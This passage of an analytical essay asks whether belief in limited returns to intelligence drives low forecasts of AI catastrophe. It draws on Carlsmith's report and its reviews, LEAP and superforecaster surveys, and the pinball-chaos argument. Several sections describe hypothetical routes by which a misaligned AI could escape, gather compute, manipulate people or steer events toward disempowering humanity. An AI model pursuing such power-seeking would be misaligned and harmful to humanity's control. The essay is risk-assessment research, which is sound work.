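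His later work also focuses on motive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all seek power to achieve them. He finds that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a strong enough version. This argument is separate from his critique of rapid self-improvement, and neither depends on the returns to intelligence being small.

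### Rival powers

Of the reviews, Aschenbrenner's is the most likely to contain the claim that intelligence has diminishing returns, because he gives a low estimate and mainly objects that a hostile AI would fail. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that society already consists of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. He describes China as a misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet hasn't taken over the world. He argues that a dangerous AI would likewise appear in a world full of other AIs, many of which people could use for defence. If it got out of hand, the US Navy could stop chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres.

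Aschenbrenner's 0.5% estimate depends on there being many comparable powers, and it would hold even if each of them gained enormously from being smarter. He considers the objection that the AI would be much smarter than everyone else, and replies that this assumes a single AI far ahead of the rest. He concedes that if someone in a garage suddenly built such a system in today's world, "we are doomed". Someone who believed in limited returns to intelligence would have no reason to concede that.

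In a long reply, Carlsmith wrote that he worries about misaligned AIs in general outperforming people and whatever tools people can still control, and that he doesn't assume one AI takes over the world. He argues that competition protects people only if they remain competitive. No single human rules the world, for example, but that doesn't help chimpanzees. He also asks the reader to imagine several powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check perfectly well while humans still had no say.

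Carlsmith also doubted that limited access to chips would make an escaped AI safe. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so an escaped system might be dangerous with a small share of the world's computers, and it could buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide it. But he conceded a point that bears directly on the returns to intelligence. His argument assumes that planning and strategic awareness give AI a competitive advantage in fields such as science, persuasion and business. He considered this highly plausible but not guaranteed, and said that its falsehood "would be a big source of comfort". Aschenbrenner hadn't pressed the point, so the two didn't debate it.

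### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Soares, who gave one of the high estimates, addressed the returns to intelligence more directly than any other reviewer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he says that the bottleneck on an overwhelming advantage is very likely high-quality thinking. His main example is a machine built from proteins and small enough to enter every human's bloodstream. He argues that cells already contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins to order, so an AI that understood protein folding well enough could design the machines and hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Soares also expects ability to rise in jumps. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

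Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing and the rest less so. He replied that technologies usually start out poor and get better. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also noted how much of the story depends on a few technologies. He found it harder to describe how an AI without tiny machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking would overpower everyone by persuasion, making money or seizing ordinary weapons. Soares thought those technologies, along with direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics, were easily enough.

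Here the two of them were close to a crux of their disagreement. If an AI could go from theory to a working weapon with hardly any experiments, scarce data would offer little protection. Soares gives reasons to think an AI could do this, but the existence of ribosomes shows only that such machinery is physically possible. It is little evidence of how many attempts would fail before a design worked.

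Carlsmith's report covers such limits more fully than any of the summaries of the low estimators' objections. He notes that an AI trying to become more capable may need trial and error, some of it "bottlenecked by real-world feedback", and that developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. He also warns against assuming that an AI could reach every physically possible level of predictive ability. Under the rules used for the other texts, this is a partial statement of the limited-returns claim. Carlsmith made it while giving the fifth premise 40%, and a year later his total was above 10%, so a person can evidently accept much of the claim and still be a high estimator.

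### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the superforecasters' review. The 21 forecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed their answers on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could revise their forecasts until May 2023. These are the medians before and after the discussion:

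| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The technology is possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
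| Total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians for the first four premises together imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to his 14%. They differ most on the fifth premise, where their median is an eighth of his. A belief in limited returns to intelligence would lower estimates for this premise, and this gap is the strongest evidence in these reviews that such a belief might be common.

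The sixth premise differs in that it concerns how bad a world run by AI would be, and someone could reject it while thinking AI all-powerful. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, which he gave as one reason for not moving further towards the superforecasters' numbers.

The fifth premise looks less decisive in the individual forecasts from 2022 than in the medians. Fifteen of the 21 forecasters gave totals below 1%. Six of those fifteen put the fifth premise at 1% or less, but another six put it at 20% or more and got their low totals from other premises. One of these six thought there was a 40% chance of disempowerment once the damage had occurred, the same as Carlsmith, but only a 5% chance that the technology would be possible by 2070.

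If all fifteen had given Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise and kept their other answers, the product would be clearly above 1% for only three of them (1.2%, 2.0% and 2.3%) and almost exactly 1% for two more. Seven would stay below 1% even if they considered disempowerment certain at that step. Those seven would therefore have been low estimators because of their other answers alone, whatever they believed about the returns to intelligence.

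The test assumes that the forecasters meant their answers to be multiplied, and some clearly didn't. One gave a total of 15% although their six answers multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% where the product is 0.007%. Soares and Kokotajlo had both warned that long chains of premises push estimates down, because people forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or hesitate to call any step nearly certain. The group's final total of 1% is also about five times the product of its medians. During the discussion, the group's median for the fifth premise fell by more than half while its median total tripled. The newcomers may partly explain why these medians moved in opposite directions.

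The numbers also don't show why a forecaster gave the fifth premise 5%. The forecaster might think the world is too chaotic for an AI to plan a takeover, trust in rival AIs, as Aschenbrenner does, or expect governments to shut everything down after the first trillion dollars of damage. The count of twelve doesn't include the written reviews that 17 of the 21 superforecasters let Good Judgment publish.

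Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and estimate the chance that by 2200 humanity has gone extinct or lost most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. The median was 6%, well above the cutoff for a low estimator. The assumption that AGI exists explains only part of the rise from 1%. The group gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070, so even if every catastrophe in the original 1% required AGI, the assumption would raise the figure only to 2.5%. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from the extra 130 years. As with the tournament's question about 2200, this fits an expectation of delay better than a belief that chaos permanently limits the returns to intelligence.

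## Expert panels and surveys of 2025 and 2026

The estimates described so far date from 2021 to mid-2023, when AI could do much less than it can now. Anyone who gave a low estimate then because they expected AI to stay mediocre now has to raise it or find another reason. The limited-returns claim is an obvious candidate, since it is compatible with any amount of progress in AI. If low estimators have been adopting this claim, it should appear more often in reasons written since 2025.

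### How the panel works

The largest new collection of reasons comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to survey every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts: 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

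The Institute invited experts policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and staff of leading AI companies. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded, so the Institute gives their answers less weight, which barely changes the results. The 2022 tournament's experts also had many ties to that movement, so comparisons between the two groups need some care.

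Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists give either the probability of an event or their 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile estimates of a quantity. Experts earn $2,000 a year for taking part and superforecasters $1,000, and the Institute adds prizes for accuracy once it knows the outcomes.

Panelists also write a rationale for each forecast. The experts' rationales average 92 words, and nearly half of the superforecasters' are longer than 100. Human judges and language models score the rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The Institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that nobody writes to please the judges. The rationales from the first three surveys total 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters.

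The Institute publishes summaries of all this text. For each question, it compares people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones and describes what "many", "several" or "a few" of them wrote, with some quotations. These summaries can show that an argument appears, but not how many people made it.

The panel's designers know the limited-returns claim. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, has argued for the strand about irreducible uncertainty. But none of the questions discussed below is directly about the claim. The closest is perhaps the Wave 5 question on when AI will match superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the Institute's summary of the answers to that question.

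### Timelines no longer separate the groups

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. The review suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

The panelists have had good reason to change their minds. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

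In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

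The superforecasters also now expect AGI at least as soon as the experts do. Both groups give a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work without costing much more. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts do. In 2022, many superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype. If superforecasters on this panel still give lower estimates of catastrophe than the experts, slower timelines can no longer explain the difference.

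The Institute also asked in Wave 8 what would enable or block AGI by 2040. That question concerns the improvement curve, and someone could expect every obstacle to AGI to be overcome while still believing in limited returns to intelligence. Even the question about impact is a poor test of this belief, because AI could matter as much as electricity by being cheap and plentiful, without ever achieving much through superhuman thinking.

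### The forecasts of catastrophe

In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. Panelists gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The first two rows of the table show the experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The other two show the tournament's medians, which were not tied to a particular scenario.

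| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the forecasts of LEAP's experts resemble those of the tournament's superforecasters when LEAP's experts assume slow progress, and those of the tournament's AI experts when they assume rapid progress. This resemblance may be a coincidence rather than a sign that the two sides in 2022 disagreed mainly about speed, because most of the gap between them remained when the Institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070.

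The estimate is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. Experts therefore think that more capable AI is considerably more dangerous. They could still accept the limited-returns claim, because the rapid scenario only reaches roughly the level at which returns are supposed to start shrinking. A third scenario, with AI far beyond the best humans, would have tested that claim better.

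The median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15% with rapid progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% of it if progress is slow.

The Institute's summary gives these medians for experts only and doesn't report their spread. The spread is probably wide, since Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts of quantities in the first three waves. The summary compares the groups on a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless, but a single transport accident could meet this threshold without involving superior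 intelligence.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a different panel of experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. They could count $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas a catastrophe as defined in Wave 9 would kill about 800 million people. Because the thresholds differ so much, one person could give both panels' answers without contradiction.

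The two scenarios can't be combined into a single estimate without a probability for each, which LEAP doesn't supply. In Wave 1, the average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a probability, but the question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert could be certain that 23% of panelists will say so and still think rapid progress almost impossible. The Institute has since corrected its wording.

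The limited-returns claim does not appear among the reasons given in Wave 9. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That argument gets no grade because it is about people acting in time. Panelists who attributed a small share of the total risk to AI argued that other dangers are substantial in their own right, which is not a claim about AI's abilities. Those who attributed a large share to it thought AI was becoming part of every route to catastrophe.

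### Reasons for doubt about science and health

The questions about science bear more directly on the claim. In *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2040, the median expert said 25% and the median superforecaster said 45%.

Panelists with low forecasts pointed out that drug approval typically takes more than ten years. Some added that the first AI-discovered drugs had moved quickly through the earliest human trials but at the usual pace through the next phase. This argument partly expresses a belief in diminishing returns to intelligence, because trials are a slow way of gathering data that reasoning can't easily replace, although some of the delay is regulatory. The belief was also partly expressed by someone who thought materials science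 wouldn't benefit much from AI without new ways of collecting data.

Superforecasters were much more optimistic than experts about drug discovery, the area where people who think scarce data limits AI would be expected to be most pessimistic. This is some evidence that superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe aren't based on the scarce-data argument. The evidence is limited, because AI could discover nearly half of new drugs without increasing the total number of new drugs.

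Several other arguments in Wave 2 resemble the limited-returns claim but are about how far or how fast AI will improve. Forecasters who expected AI to use little electricity often predicted diminishing returns, by which they meant that ever larger models would bring smaller gains in ability. A roboticist called AI for robots "severely data restricted", meaning that developers lack examples to train it on. Forecasters who gave low estimates on mathematics doubted that AI could do truly creative work, a view that has been hard to maintain since an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture.

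The panelists' answers about AI's remaining weaknesses in 2030 come closest to a belief in diminishing returns. Some expected AI to be superhuman in mathematics and coding but to struggle with informal reasoning about "the messy open world". Heylighen makes nearly the same distinction but attributes the difficulty to the world's own uncertainty, whereas these panelists attributed it to the design of current AI and thought a breakthrough could fix it.

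The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, which ran in June and July 2026 and covered the possible benefits of AI. This wave comes closer than any other to measuring belief about returns to intelligence, because panelists had to assume a level of AI ability and predict what it would achieve. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

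Many panelists nevertheless doubted that new treatments would do much in the near term, because people die of these diseases due to poverty and poor health systems. This view is related to, but distinct from, a belief in diminishing returns to intelligence. A clinic without staff or electricity limits what a brilliant drug designer can achieve, but that limit doesn't come from chaos, irreducible uncertainty or missing data.

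If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at practically everything by 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% in the past two decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Those are modest returns from such a technology. Yet in the same scenario, the panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, which is high. Many of these experts therefore seem to expect AI to face serious obstacles in the economy without concluding that catastrophe is unlikely.

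### Has the claim become more common?

The table grades the main sceptical reasons from the three waves. The grades were designed for arguments about a hostile AI, so "adjacent" here covers any obstacle to what a capable AI could achieve, except the three in the limited-returns claim.

| Wave and question | Sceptical reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2, drug sales | Human trials and approval take years | Partial |
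| 2, AI in materials science | Usable data is lacking | Partial |
| 2, electricity use | Larger models bring smaller gains | None |
| 2, mathematics | AI can't do truly creative work | None |
| 2, robots | Training data is scarce | None |
| 9, catastrophe caused by AI | Smaller disasters will prompt protective rules | None |
| 9, AI's share of total risk | Other dangers are substantial | None |
| 10, deaths from disease | Poverty and poor health systems | Adjacent |

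There are still no explicit statements that intelligence has diminishing returns. There are two partial statements, compared with one in the tournament, but they are weak evidence of an increase because both answer questions about science, where people naturally write about experiments and data. The published reasons for answers to the catastrophe question contain less of the claim than in 2022, when one team came close to stating it. This decline may not be real, because a short summary of hundreds of rationales inevitably leaves out some detail.

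The comparison with 2023 has to rely on numerical estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that in the Institute's debate that year, the concerned group's median was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' estimate and the low figure that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for permanent disempowerment are both compatible with a belief in limited returns, but we can't tell from either whether the forecasters held it. People can even give identical forecasts for opposite reasons. In Wave 4, for example, some panelists attributed the high value of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn those companies a great deal of money.

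So far, then, the claim has become more prominent in essays such as Heylighen's than in forecasters' published reasons.

### Two attempts to classify the disagreement

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

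Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

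None of the nine statements measures belief about returns to intelligence. The one about turning AI off comes closest, but a person might trust the off switch because they expect AI to be obedient. Field took the statements from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, which a language model extracted, so the limited-returns claim evidently wasn't among the top nine. But the interviewees were responding to standard arguments for AI risk, which may have led them to discuss AI's goals more than its power.

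Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI risk to read, their views hardly changed.

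That last result fits better with *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which traces the disagreement to assumptions about history and technological change. It divides writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological development follows over the long term.

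Someone who believes in limited returns would be a skeptic in this scheme, but could agree with the transformationalists on the first question and expect superhuman AI soon. The scheme has no separate question about what such an AI could achieve. Fisher and Severini's example of a weak transformationalist is Nick Bostrom, who made a "posthuman" future conditional on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Both conditions concern whether superintelligence will arrive, and he takes its power for granted. Fisher and Severini classify arguments and didn't survey anyone, so their work can't show how many skeptics believe in limited returns.

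### The missing correlation

No published study appears to have measured how belief in limited returns to intelligence correlates with estimates of AI catastrophe. Field correlated respondents' beliefs with each other, but included no statement about such returns and measured concern by agreement with statements rather than by asking for a probability.

Many of the same people presumably answered Waves 9 and 10, so the Forecasting Research Institute could already run a rough test of whether those who expect less growth from rapid AI progress also give lower estimates of catastrophe. The result would be hard to interpret, because a panelist might forecast modest growth for reasons other than diminishing returns to intelligence. They might expect regulation or poverty to limit growth, or think AI is cheap labour that will soon run short of customers.

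A better survey item would vary only intelligence. It could ask panelists to imagine a single AI system that reasons as well as the best human experts, works at human speed, cannot copy itself and starts with $10 million, and then ask how likely it is to control $10 billion within ten years. The next question would ask the same about a system that reasons far better than any human but is otherwise identical. Someone who answers 1% and then 2% believes in much smaller returns to intelligence than someone who answers 1% and then 60%. Similar pairs about laboratory research and election forecasting would show whether people see limits everywhere or only in some fields, and a follow-up question could ask whether they blame chaos, irreducible uncertainty or scarce data.

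The Institute would then compare these answers with each person's catastrophe estimate. Half the panel, chosen at random, should give the catastrophe estimate first, in case thinking about the limits of intelligence lowers it. With all 339 experts, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.15. With the 60 superforecasters alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.36 for the same chance of detection.

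Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the belief causes the low estimate, since people who already think catastrophe unlikely may find the limited-returns claim appealing. The survey should therefore collect two further estimates, one assuming that returns beyond human level are small and one assuming they are large. If a sceptic gives 0.1% in both cases, their estimate doesn't depend on the claim, however firmly they believe it.

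## A pinball table and the weather: the argument from chaos

Low estimators seldom mention chaos in their published reasons, but it is the part of the limited-returns claim closest to a proof. The research group AI Impacts made the argument in a 2023 series of articles, which the essay by Heninger and Johnson introduces. Heninger and Johnson dispute the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a mind that knew every force and the position of every object could calculate the whole future. If he were right, more intelligence would always bring more foresight. They answer that nobody can know the present exactly, and that in a chaotic system approximate knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction.

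### Twelve collisions

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through the argument for an idealised table. Three discs stand at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it hits a disc. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

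Suppose the ball travels a tiny distance ε to one side of the intended line. It hits the first disc at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces a slightly different way. The surface there is turned by an angle of at least ε/R, and the bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is at least 2Lε/R from where it should be. With these dimensions, each collision multiplies the error by at least five, so after N collisions

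$$\varepsilon_N \ge \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N \varepsilon_0 = 5^N \varepsilon_0$$

Ten collisions multiply the error by about 9.8 million. After twelve, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has grown to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball may miss the next disc. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, whatever its equipment, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 collisions.

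The exact number is open to challenge. Heninger argues that nobody can place the ball more accurately than the width of an atom, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. But by a rough calculation, the limit for an 80-gram steel ball is near 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. Heat and the atomic structure of the ball and discs are better reasons for an atomic-scale limit. The correction hardly matters, though, because ten million times more precision would let someone predict only ten more collisions.

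### What precision buys

To find how far ahead anyone can predict, set the final error equal to the largest error Δ that the forecaster can tolerate, and solve for the number of collisions. The second formula is the equivalent for a system that changes continuously, where T is the prediction horizon and λ is the rate at which errors grow:

$$N = \frac{\ln(\Delta/\varepsilon_0)}{\ln 5} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

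The table applies the first formula to the pinball table, with a tolerance of 2 cm.

| Error in the starting position | Collisions before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict about 4.3 more collisions, however good the measurements already are. Returns to precision are therefore logarithmic, as Heninger and Johnson note, which makes them diminishing in an exact sense. But a machine that measured to the nearest atom could still predict nearly four times as far ahead as a player accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, so diminishing returns don't imply that people are already near the limit of what can be predicted. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces if it could design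 better cameras or machine the parts more precisely.

Intelligence could also help in ways other than more precise measurement. An agent might pick a plan that tolerates larger errors, though this too brings only logarithmic gains. Finding or creating a situation where errors grow slowly would help much more, because halving the growth rate doubles how far ahead the agent can predict. With discs twice as wide, for example, atomic precision would be enough to predict about 22 collisions instead of 12. And if the agent can look at the ball again partway through, the count of predictable collisions restarts from that point.

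### From prediction to power

Heninger and Johnson infer that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, because planning requires prediction. They add that even statistical forecasts fail for some kinds of chaos, because the averages may drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

The pinball calculation supports the claim about prediction, but the way professionals play casts doubt on the claim about planning. Heninger points out that they avoid the region where the ball's motion is chaotic by catching it on a flipper, then shooting it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Heninger takes this as confirmation of the argument, since the players are working around a real limit. But players want a high score, and the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't cap the score. A player who could predict 13 bounces would gain almost nothing, and one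 who kept shooting the ball up the ramp could go on scoring without predicting any bounces.

AI Impacts makes only modest claims about what the argument rules out. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that ends in tiny factories able to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan ridiculous, but AI Impacts adds that the story is "not a crux for many people". It also doubts that humans helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

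Chaos may matter more for manipulation. AI Impacts reports that errors in predicting chaotic activity among neurons typically grow severalfold in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. An AI therefore couldn't test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and choose the one that works. But *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) rejects as "clearly false" the stronger claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general. People usually keep appointments, for example. A swindler also doesn't need a simulation, because they can watch the victim's face and adjust what they say. AI Impacts suggests studying how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, but had not yet done so.

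The argument from chaos may matter little even to someone who takes chaos seriously. *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, by an AI Impacts researcher, puts the chance of doom at "Maybe 3%", slightly too high to count as a low estimate. The essay uses unpredictable microscopic fluctuations to argue that an ordinary computer could never emulate a brain, which is a doubt about building very capable AI. Its view of how much AI will change the world is based instead on the disappointing effect of earlier information technology on productivity.

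### Steering what nobody can forecast

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, reportedly hoped to predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

To keep a pinball between the discs for 100 collisions with a single launch, a player would need a starting error no larger than about 10⁻⁷² m, which is far below any length that has meaning in physics. A machine that nudged the ball after every collision would need an accuracy of only a tenth of a millimetre, because the error would grow to just half a millimetre before the next nudge. It could wait three collisions between nudges, but not four. So the machine only has to predict the ball's path slightly beyond its next nudge. Heninger's rules forbid nudging, but an AI trying to gain power wouldn't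 have to follow such a rule.

Chaos also means the agent needs only small nudges to change where the ball goes. Moving the ball by six thousandths of a millimetre shifts its position by 2 cm five collisions later. The agent can aim that shift only if it knows the ball's position equally precisely, but if it does, a sensitive system is easier to steer than a stable one.

Engineers already control unstable systems in this way. Fast electronics keep the hot plasma in a fusion reactor in place, when it would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough, with no measurement or calculation. These cases show that chaos need not prevent control, but they are poor evidence for high returns to intelligence, because they rely on speed instead. Someone could accept this reply and still believe that returns to intelligence are limited,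 while fearing AI because of its speed.

The same trade-off appears in economics. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, model a planner who receives new forecasts in every period and can change course each time, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the change. That cost favours long-range forecasts, since early warning lets the planner make many small changes instead of one large one. But they find that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

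Some decisions can't be adjusted later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of this research, gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. How far chaos protects people from a hostile AI therefore depends on what the AI attempts. An AI that launched a single attack it couldn't call back or repeat would be in the farmer's position, but one that gradually gathered money, allies and control of computers could correct its mistakes every day.

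Another objection is that people face the same unpredictable storms, markets and neighbours, and they have still built cities and travelled to the moon. To conclude from chaos that AI couldn't overpower humanity, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. That is hard to reconcile with the continuing progress of science. An AI could also outdo people without making long forecasts. If neither side in a conflict can forecast more than ten days ahead, a side that can forecast nine days still has an advantage over one that can forecast five.

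### Control needs access

Defenders of the argument have a good answer to part of this, which is that steering a chaotic system works only while the controller can keep observing and adjusting it. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, in which aircraft release particles to encourage rain. People can influence the weather this way, but to control it they would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew. If the controller can't observe or adjust the system for longer than the prediction horizon, its earlier actions no longer determine what happens.

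This is a much bigger problem for an AI with only a brief or narrow connection to the world. The confined AI in the story about a tone of voice can't correct its plan once the listener has left the room. If brains are chaotic, a manipulated person who spends a few weeks out of the AI's reach may also drift from what it intended. But beliefs and habits can be quite stable, and people do stay loyal to causes without daily reminders.

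Unlike a pinball, people can also respond to an AI's small interventions with corrections of their own, and may need less intelligence to undo those interventions than the AI needed to plan them. They can also sometimes choose at random, which makes them harder to predict. Heninger guesses that pinball designers do something similar when they make certain ramps release extra balls, which brings chaos back into a game that skill had made dull.

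The counter-reply is much weaker against an AI deployed throughout the economy, which would constantly receive new information and have many opportunities to act. The AI systems in Carlsmith's scenario would presumably have both by the time they could disempower humanity. Chaos alone therefore hardly justifies the confidence in limited returns that a sceptic would need to bring Carlsmith's total down to 1%.

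### How close people are to the ceiling

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016, a preprint of a paper published in 2017) reviews a more general form of the argument, made by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He argued that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead anyone looks, until more computing power no longer helps, and that this limits how intelligently any entity can act.

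Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that they matter much in practice. Research suggests that human experts rarely foresee everything, and instead recognise the kind of situation they are in, respond, and respond again when it changes. In most games, a strong player can't work out a winning strategy before the first move but still beats a weak player. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who class poker and warfare as highly uncertain activities in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds.

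Sotala also has a biological reason to expect room above the human level. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and the brain's energy needs limit its number of cells. Since these constraints have nothing to do with how predictable the world is, it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence just where further gains cease to be useful. This is a persuasive reason not to assume that people are at the ceiling, but it doesn't indicate how far above them the ceiling is.

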